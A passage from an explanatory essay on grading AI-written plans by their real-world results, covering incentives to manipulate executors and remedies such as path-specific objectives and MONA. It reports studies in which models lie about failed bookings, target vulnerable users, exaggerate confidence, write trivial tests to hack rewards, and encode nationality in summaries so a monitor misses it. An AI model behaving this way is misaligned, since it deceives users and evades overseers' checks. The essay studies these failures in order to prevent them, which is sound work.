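| Reasons | An explanation of why second visits matter | The team adapts the plan sensibly |
| Targets and reminders | A weekly count of children still to reach | Effort doesn't lapse |
| Monitoring | Daily reports on each nurse's visits | Nurses fear being seen to fall behind |
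| Overstated certainty | A claim that the plan has worked everywhere | Doubtful teams comply |
| False urgency | An invented date for funding cuts | The team works longer hours |
| Hidden alternatives | No mention of a method the team might prefer | The team doesn't switch |
| Dependence | Instructions without the reasoning behind them | The team has to keep asking the planner |

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use similar categories for manipulative behaviour by language models in general. They distinguish shaping what users believe (for example, by overstating certainty), drawing them into longer or repeated interaction (for example, by encouraging dependence), and steering them towards particular choices (for example, by hiding alternatives).

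A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the team knew about it. A checklist works just as well when everyone knows it is there to prevent memory lapses, while an invented deadline stops working once the team learns it was invented.

Monitoring passes this test because it works only if the nurses know about it, but it can still be oppressive. So it also matters whether the team can object to the plan or change it without being punished, and whether someone with authority over the team has approved the monitoring. The ministry may have good reasons to require daily reports, but a planner shouldn't introduce them just because other districts that used them had better results.

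Even honest influence can be unacceptable if it harms the executors in ways the result omits. A weekly target may raise coverage because nurses give up their days off, and the result includes the extra children but not the lost days. Other harm appears only after the plan is graded. Suppose an invented deadline adds 3 points to this year's result, but the team finds out and trusts the ministry less, which lowers results by 2 points in each of the next two years. The district loses a point overall, but the plan's grade rises by 3 points and the losses count against later plans.

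*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) presents a harder case, in which exaggeration helps the person it misleads. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph showed, then saw advice with a confidence level and could change their answer. The advice was right about 80% of the time, but people changed their response only about half the time. Their final accuracy on the four tasks ranged from 73.6% to 77.1%, so many would have done better to trust the advice more.

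The researchers used these responses to train a model of how people react to advice. They then adjusted the displayed confidence to maximise people's predicted accuracy, without changing which answer the advice recommended. If A is the original confidence on a log-odds scale, the displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β))),

where α and β are chosen by the optimisation. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is honest. With α = β = 1, a confidence of 60% appears as about 80%. In experiments with hundreds of participants, advice that appeared more confident than it should have been improved people's final answers.

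This is close to grading a planner by results, because the method optimised the advice for what people did with it, and the advice ended up expressing too much confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. Their model also predicted that people respond most strongly to advice that is confident and wrong. Exaggerating confidence may help on average, but it removes the information people need to spot the exceptions.

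### Whether noise protects against this

Noise could prevent the planner from learning to exaggerate. To detect B's 4-point lead over A with 80% power, the ministry would need about 2,400 executions of each plan. Detecting C's 12-point lead would take about 270. With 100 districts, comparing A and B would take 48 years, which is too long for the ministry to learn from its own results that B is better.

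Noise makes a 2-point gain from persuasive wording as hard to detect as a 2-point gain from better clinic sites, so it slows learning without favouring honest improvements. It matters more which gains are larger and how often the planner can use them.

In the vaccination example, team performance varies more than plan quality. Wording that lifts a typical team's performance by 0.6 standard deviations would add 3 points, whereas a plan one standard deviation better would add only 2. If half of all plans contain such wording, detecting its effect takes about 320 executions, compared with 720 for a 2-point improvement in content. However, much of the variation between teams comes from staffing and experience, which wording can't change, so a wide spread shows only that wording may have room to affect performance.

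Persuasive wording also applies more widely than most content. Market clinics help only where families go to markets, while a claim of certainty can go into any plan. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of district, and each has its own best clinic arrangement, which adds 2 points. Learning all ten arrangements takes about 7,200 executions. If exaggeration adds 2 points everywhere, learning to exaggerate takes only about 720, because every district provides evidence about it. This seems to me the main reason to expect influence to be easier to learn than better content when results are scarce.

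Reducing noise doesn't help with this problem. If the developers subtract the effect of rainfall from the results, the planner can more easily learn where to put clinics, but also that false deadlines work.

### Training on the reactions of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round of training, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations served as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

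The task most like planning is called action-advice. A simulated user asks whether to do something risky for the first time, such as gambling online. After the assistant replies, the user decides whether to do it and later rates the conversation. In this test, users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to give higher ratings. The advice therefore affects the rating through the user's action, much as a plan affects the result through its execution. During training, the model learned to leave out the action's harmful consequences, and users became much more likely to act.

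In another task, the assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it hadn't tried to book, or to cast doubt on the trip. A planner could gain in a similar way if the health team counts its own vaccinations, because a plan that encourages overcounting raises the measured result without protecting more children.

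Williams and colleagues also tested whether a model would single out vulnerable people. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other users appropriate advice.

In follow-up tests, half of the users were vulnerable, and the model could target them even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. It used a preference for red over blue to identify them when that was the only difference from other users. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, it tried to tell them apart during the conversation, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

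A planner needs a description of each team to suit its plans to that team, but it could also use the description to identify which teams will believe an exaggeration. Williams and colleagues point out that paid graders are generally less exposed to such targeting, because the model knows nothing about the individual who will grade it. In a country with 100 districts, however, 2% is two districts, which would provide very little data for learning to target them.

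The researchers had mixed success in preventing the harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce it in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less able to detect.

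This study is good evidence that models can learn such behaviour, but weaker evidence of how often they would. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead consistently to better ratings, or for a booking tool to fail every time. They also found no clear increase in harm when they extended conversations to up to ten steps, which they blame on unstable training. A year-long plan might therefore offer more opportunities for influence than these tests could reveal, or training on it might work less well.

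### Training on what an audience chooses

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on choices instead of ratings, which is a step closer to training on results. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A panel of 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each, and training reinforced the version the majority preferred. The prompts told the models to be truthful.

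The trained models usually became more successful and more deceptive. With one training method, the share of the model Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts. In its election messages, the share rose from 5.70% to 7.23%. But with the same method, Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became more popular, so success doesn't always require deception.

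Some of the other increases are too small to mean much. El and Zou report that misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% with the other training method, but that is from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The same training hardly improved Qwen's sales.

In the study's one check with real people, participants chose between pitches by the original and trained versions of Llama, and preferred the trained version's 56.2% of the time. This shows that what a model learns from simulated buyers can carry over to people. However, participants only said which description made them more likely to buy, and didn't spend any money or live with the purchase.

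Telling a model to pursue an outcome can also make it more manipulative without any training. *CogManip* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 with and without instructions such as to steer the user towards a particular option. When given such a goal, the models tended to use emotional tactics that weakened users' resistance. Instructions to respect users' autonomy generally reduced the most harmful manipulation. Developers who tell a planner to maximise adherence could therefore make it more manipulative before training starts.

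### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case with real users involved GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

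OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the increase in sycophancy. This makes the ratings a likely contributor but doesn't establish that they were the main cause.

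OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had reacted well. The new reward had trained the model to win this kind of approval, so the users' reactions were unlikely to reveal the fault. Testing a planner by its results has the same weakness, because a plan that successfully deceives its team gets better results.

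A proper test would examine how a plan influences people as well as whether it works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measure how often a model uses manipulative methods separately from how much those methods change people's beliefs and decisions. Grading by results measures only the effects of those methods.

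Grading by users' approval can also reward dependence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with the AI assistant Claude and flagged those that might leave users less able to form their own judgements or act on them. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper suggests that this may reflect a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but that people may also genuinely want to defer.

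This evidence is only indirect for plans that people execute, because none of these studies trained a planner on what happened after people carried out its plans. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than a district health team, and approval is a different target from a result. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up immediately, but it gets more children vaccinated only if it makes the team work better. Grading by results is therefore likely to discourage flattery that has no effect on the work, but still to reward deception that improves the results.

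### How well AI can persuade people

A planner can gain from influence only if its writing can change what people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans, who competed for cash prizes, included professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

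The advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one of them to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell which persuaders made things up. Plan B's exaggerations might therefore work about as well as true statements, at least until the team sees the results.

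For plans, changes in behaviour matter more than changes in opinion. In one of the experiments, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. However, people donated immediately, and it cost them very little.

The effects also faded. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate four and a half months later. A persuasive plan delivered in January may have little direct influence by autumn, unless it leads the team to make early commitments that are hard to reverse, such as hiring staff.

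Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems to persuade, so the study measures their ability to persuade rather than any tendency to do so unasked. The systems could also answer objections, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. A written plan can't respond to a sceptical nurse, although a planner that also answers the team's questions during the year could.

### Why the problem may be small

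These limits on what a written plan can do support a reasonable case that planners have little room to manipulate anyone. A planner that writes a single document for a team can't make the team dependent on it or adjust its approach to their reactions. Many tasks, such as recommending which box to use for an order, leave no room for rhetoric. The ministry can also read each plan before sending it out, which Drexler counts as an advantage of plans over autonomous action.

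Writing only one plan per team limits how a planner can manage its executors but doesn't remove the incentive to do so. Training combines the results of many one-off plans, so the planner can learn which wording works on teams in general. Everitt and colleagues' criterion applies to a single decision, and Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate users in conversations of only one or two turns. Narrow tasks provide better protection, but that protection still depends on what the system controls. Vodrahalli and colleagues changed only where a marker appeared on a scale.

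Reviewers should catch an invented funding deadline, since the ministry knows its own deadlines. They are less likely to catch an omitted alternative, because they would have to think of it themselves. The effect of review on training also depends on what happens to rejected plans. If the developers discard them, the B plans that get through still succeed 44% of the time, and training still favours B over A. If rejected plans are instead graded at 20%, the success rate without a plan, and reviewers never reject A plans, B's average grade falls below A's once reviewers reject more than a sixth of B plans. Grading rejected plans this way would discourage the exaggerations that reviewers notice, but the planner could still learn subtler ones, as the booking assistant did when it switched from lying to discouragement.

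Annual plans produce few results, which is a stronger reason to doubt that this would happen with them. A ministry that gets 100 results a year can barely train a planner to choose good clinic sites, let alone to deceive particular teams. The risk is probably greatest where tasks are short and results plentiful, as in sales or customer service, because millions of results can show even a small gain from exaggeration. A ministry might still have the problem if it bought a planner that had learned to exaggerate in one of those settings.

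## Training objectives that exclude gains made through the executor

To keep a planner from gaining by frightening or misleading its team, developers can hold the team's behaviour fixed when they calculate the grade, or grade the plan before the team acts. Either approach can remove the reward for inventing a deadline, but it also affects what else the planner learns.

### Path-specific objectives

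The path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues proposed gives an agent no credit for effects that pass through a chosen part of the world. They call this part delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. For a planner, the delicate part is the team's execution, and the calculation has three steps:

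1. Choose a default plan p₀, such as the ministry's standard plan.
2. Estimate how the team would execute p₀.
3. Score the new plan p as if the team executed it in that way.

In the notation of the causal model,

score(p) = average of f(p, g(p₀, H), U).

This formula uses g(p₀, H) where ordinary grading uses g(p, H), the team's execution of the new plan. The planner still gets credit for better clinic sites, because p remains the formula's first argument, but it gets no credit for the gain made through the executor. The default must not depend on the plan under evaluation, or the planner could use it to influence its own score.

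In the earlier example of plans A, B and C, a team that ignores its plan succeeds 20% of the time. If half of the teams would follow the default plan, the scores are as follows.

| | Success if followed | Teams that follow it | Actual success | Score with adherence fixed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Plan B, overstated certainty | 50% | 80% | 44% | 35% |
| Plan C, clearer version of A | 60% | 80% | 52% | 40% |

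Plan B now scores 5 points below A, so deception no longer raises the score. But C also loses its 12-point lead over A, because the score excludes every change in adherence, whatever caused it. Training on this score therefore doesn't reward the planner for writing clearly.

B would rank below A at any fixed level of adherence above zero. For other plans, the ranking can depend on the level chosen. The earlier plan to send both vaccines and nurses to villages does better than simple reminders if teams complete 90% of steps, but worse if they complete 60%.

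Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate behaviour under the default. The most principled is to simulate how the team would respond to a trusted default plan. Without a good simulator, developers can use a rule for how such teams usually change, for example that adherence falls by two points a month. The simplest is to assume the team stays as it was when the plan arrived.

### Experiments with path-specific objectives

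In the first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route, while an agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long one.

The second agent still responds to where the person is. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the short route. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 with a penalty of 11 for each push. A planner trained this way could likewise write a more ambitious plan for a team that already works hard, but it would get no reward for making a team work harder.

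The second experiment simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who got good recommendations visited more often. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to earn users' loyalty. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. These methods added less than 15% to the training time. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

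### Choosing what to hold fixed

The first difficulty with plans is deciding what counts as execution. If it covers everything the team does, holding it fixed gives nearly every plan the same score as the default, because a plan affects results only through the team's actions. The developers have to hold something narrower fixed, such as the share of steps the team completes or the hours it works.

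The recommendation experiment suggests a finer division. Developers could reward a plan for being easier to understand but hold fixed how strongly the team believes in it. Plan C would then score 52% again. The version of C that also exaggerates actually succeeds 56% of the time, but it would score 52% too, because the gain from exaggeration would not count.

Holding the team's belief fixed extends the method beyond what the experiments tested and would be hard to do. The ministry could ask team leaders, before they start, what the plan requires and how likely they think it is to work, but the two answers may depend on each other. Holding belief fixed also removes credit for persuading a doubtful team with true reasons. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe and that deciding what is delicate is an ethical choice.

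### Estimating the score from real results

Suppose a lottery gives some districts plan A, some plan B and some no plan. As in the earlier instrument estimate, the effect of following a plan is its gain over no plan divided by the share of teams that follow it, which is 20/0.5 = 40 points for A and 24/0.8 = 30 points for B. With adherence fixed at 50%, each plan's score is the 20% success rate without a plan plus half of this effect, which gives 40% for A and 35% for B, as in the table.

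This estimate again describes only the teams that follow the plan. If B's exaggeration attracts weak teams that gain less from any plan, B's score will be too low for reasons unrelated to its content. The estimates are also noisy. Even if the developers knew the exact adherence rate for each plan and the exact success rate without a plan, they would need about 1,050 executions of each plan to detect A's 5-point lead with 80% power. With 100 districts, that would take 21 years.

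When effects unfold over several steps, experiments generally can't identify the score. Suppose the new plan raises attendance in March. Higher attendance means more vaccinated children, which should count toward the score, but it also encourages the team to work harder in April, which should not. To calculate the score, the developers need to know what would happen if attendance rose as it did under the new plan but the team responded as if attendance had been what it would be under the default. An experiment can't show this because it can't put one district in both situations.

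Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) for this result. The theorem exempts effects within a single time step, but a planner that writes only one document a year doesn't clearly qualify, because its team keeps reacting to events throughout the year. Additional assumptions can make the score calculable. Developers can build these assumptions into a simulator, but they then depend on the simulator matching how real teams react.

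### Side effects on the team

Side effects on the team remain, so the method is safe only if unintended effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives random fumbling. Preferences in their recommendation experiment were not stable in this sense, because accurate recommendations changed them even when the recommender had no incentive to change them.

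A health team may not be stable either. A plan that schedules clinics six days a week may score well at the default level of effort because more clinics reach more children, but it also exhausts the nurses, which the score does not count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines influence incentives more broadly, to include accidental side effects, so a planner trained on a path-specific objective could still have one by that definition.

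Ignoring execution can also make a bad plan score well. Suppose plan D succeeds 70% of the time if a team follows it, but demands so much that only 10% of teams do. Its actual success rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%, the worst of the four plans. Training with adherence fixed at 50% would still favour D, because it would score 45%, the best of the four.

The score may be more useful for choosing which plans to review than as a reward. The gap between a plan's actual result and its score is the gain made through the executor. The developers could look for types of plan with large gaps and ask reviewers whether the gain came from clear writing or false claims. They would need results from many similar plans, because the gap for any single plan would be mostly noise.

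### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid having to estimate what the executor would have done. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step i gets credit for

reward at step i + expected rewards at all later steps.

In MONA it gets credit for

immediate reward at step i + overseer's approval at step i.

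An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing what follows. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

If a planner writes a plan in January and revises it every month, ordinary training credits the January plan with everything that follows, including how the team reacts to its wording. Under MONA, the planner might receive an immediate reward for keeping the January plan within budget, plus approval from an official who has read it. The team's later behaviour does not affect that reward. If a plan has no measurable result until the end of the year, the planner learns almost entirely from approval, so developers who adopt MONA largely give up grading by results.

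MONA targets what the paper calls multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Using the same criterion as Everitt and colleagues, the paper proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

### What the MONA experiments found

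Two of the three experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. The program earned more reward for passing more of those tests. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged.

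The MONA model received the same rewards as the ordinary model, except that the program's reward no longer counted towards the tests. It scored lower on its own tests than the ordinary model did, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

The other experiment more closely resembles a planner and its executor. The model summarised a loan application and then decided, from the summary alone, whether to accept it. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model monitored the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality.

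Right decisions earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, and the highest average possible without using nationality was 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored above 0.4. It described English applicants, who should be rejected according to the data, in a more doubtful tone than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and the monitor penalised almost none of this. The MONA model reached about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

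In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and earn the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the original experiment's published data. Ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA.

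These MONA figures come from training with an ideal overseer, whose approval the researchers calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced this overseer with simple models that learned to approve from examples. The best agent trained with these models never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

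### The cost of relying on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that MONA may reduce performance. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it beforehand. They also prove that MONA can find an optimal policy if the approval is ideal. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from that point on, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

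Approval may be a weak training signal for plans. Experts' scores for written research ideas poorly predicted the ideas' scores after execution, and Planorama's users could barely tell which of two plans would help more. If officials judge vaccination plans no better, their approval would teach the planner little about what works.

Whether the safety is worth the loss depends on how much harm the planner could do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary for much more capable systems whose strategies people can't evaluate.

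### When influence shifts to the overseer

A planner rewarded for approval may learn to persuade the official who approves its plans rather than persuading the team. MONA doesn't prevent undesired behaviour that takes a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. A plan written as one document is a single step, so MONA doesn't prevent exaggeration that wins approval.

Under MONA, an official who believes a false claim rewards it, and the reward does not change if the plan fails. But an official who recognises an invented deadline can reject it, even if it would have made the team work harder. MONA is therefore most useful when the overseer can check a plan's claims better than the team can. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which might mean approving a plan's clinic sites, staffing and instructions to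 nurses separately.

The overseer can take time over this and even commission research, but should not base approval on what the plan achieved. Relying on forecasts can cause a similar problem. According to the paper, traders in a prediction market on the loan task could notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick. A forecasting model trained on past vaccination results might predict 44% success for plan B and 40% for plan A, and an official who approved plans based on these forecasts would again be rewarding exaggeration.

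Freezing the executor doesn't solve the problem either. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen copy of a language model and used the reward from its decisions as the approval. The model in training quickly learned to slant the tone of its summaries so that the frozen model rejected English applicants. It could do this because the frozen model's decisions still depended on what it read.

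Of these experiments, this one comes closest to grading a plan with an assumed executor, because a path-specific objective holds the executor's behaviour fixed. The frozen executors in EAGLET and TraceLift still respond to the plan, so a planner can gain by manipulating them.

### Simpler grading rules

Developers might prefer rules that need neither a default plan nor an overseer. The table below gives the four plans' scores under several such rules. The last row assumes that a rewriter puts every plan into clear, neutral language, after which 80% of teams given plan A, B or C follow it, but only 10% follow plan D because it is still too demanding.

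| Grade | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 40% | 44% | 52% | 25% |
| Adherence fixed at 50% | 40% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| Perfect execution | 60% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Uplift, in points | +20 | +24 | +32 | +5 |
| Result after neutral rewriting | 52% | 44% | 52% | 25% |

These scores follow from the example's assumptions. They show what each rule would favour, but not how quickly a real planner would learn it.

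### Grading as if execution were perfect

Assuming perfect execution removes the reward for persuasion, because no plan can raise adherence above 100%. It also removes any penalty for asking too much, so D comes first. A planner could go further and require three nurses to visit every family each week. That plan might rank highest in a simulator that gives the nurses unlimited time.

Evaluators may apply a rough version of this rule to real results by not counting failures against the planner when the team departed from the plan. This gives the planner an incentive to word plans so that failures look like the team's fault. Suppose 100 districts receive plan A, 40 succeed and 60 fail, and 40 of the failures are in districts that didn't follow the plan. If the evaluators ignore those 40 failures, A's success rate rises from 40% to 40 out of 60, or 67%.

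Now suppose the plan also tells teams to keep to every date in the schedule and to adapt the schedule to local needs. A team can hardly do both, so evaluators can find a departure from the plan in almost any district that failed. If they exclude 54 of the 60 failures for this reason, the plan's success rate becomes 40 out of 46, or 87%. The added instructions raise the measured rate by 20 points, although no more districts succeed.

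Other wording could have the same effect. A planner might write that success depends on following every step in full, or include so many minor requirements that no team meets them all. Training would reinforce such wording because plans that contained it lost fewer marks, whether or not the planner intended to blame anyone. This is an inference from the grading rule, and the experiments on path-specific objectives and MONA don't test it.

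The simplest protection is to count every failure, whoever seems to be at fault, and to use records of departures from the plan only to learn what went wrong. Evaluators should also examine successful districts in the same way. If successful teams ignored a requirement just as often, ignoring it probably didn't cause the failures.

### Crediting only uplift

Uplift removes the advantage of a planner whose teams would have done well anyway. But it includes the effects of deception, because the plan caused those too, so B still scores higher than A.

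If developers add up uplift over several years, they may also reward plans that make a team dependent on them. Suppose a team succeeds 20% of the time alone and 40% with a plan, an uplift of 20 points. After years of instructions without reasons, it succeeds only 5% of the time alone and 35% with a plan. The uplift has risen to 30 points, although the team now does worse both with and without a plan. Grading each plan only on its own year removes the reward for weakening the team, but later plans still get credit for the team's lost ability. Developers could avoid that by measuring uplift against the team's success rate before it first received an AI-written plan. None of these MONA or path-specific experiments tests how a planner would respond to such a grade.

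### Passing plans through a neutral rewriter

Alternatively, a second model could rewrite each plan in a standard style before the team sees it. Of the simpler rules, this one ranks the example plans best. Plans A and C tie because the rewriter makes both equally clear. B no longer benefits from exaggerating, and D is still penalized for asking too much. The planner has no incentive to write clearly, but this matters less because the team gets a clear plan anyway. The developers can also use the measured results directly, without estimating what the team would have done under another plan.

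The method depends on whether the rewriter can separate style from content. The rewriter can delete "this has worked everywhere", but an invented funding deadline looks like a fact the team needs. A neutral rewriter might even make the false deadline more believable by stating it plainly. It also can't restore an alternative the planner left out, and it would probably keep an oppressive demand for daily reports because that is part of the plan.

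The loan experiment gives another reason for caution, because the model conveyed nationality through factual points as well as emotional words. To get a rejection, it sometimes drew attention to missing information, such as the applicant's credit history. A rewriter that preserved every factual point would preserve this signal too. The experiment didn't include a rewriter, but with enough results, a planner might learn which kinds of influence survive rewriting, as the loan model learned what would sway a frozen reader.

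A rewriter can also damage good plans. If it deletes the reasons for a step because they sound persuasive, the team may not know how to adapt that step when a road floods. The rewriter's mistakes would then affect the planner's grade. To estimate their effect, the ministry could have reviewers check that the original plan contains nothing false, then randomly send some districts the original and others the rewritten version. If the rewritten plans do worse, the rewriter is probably removing something teams need.
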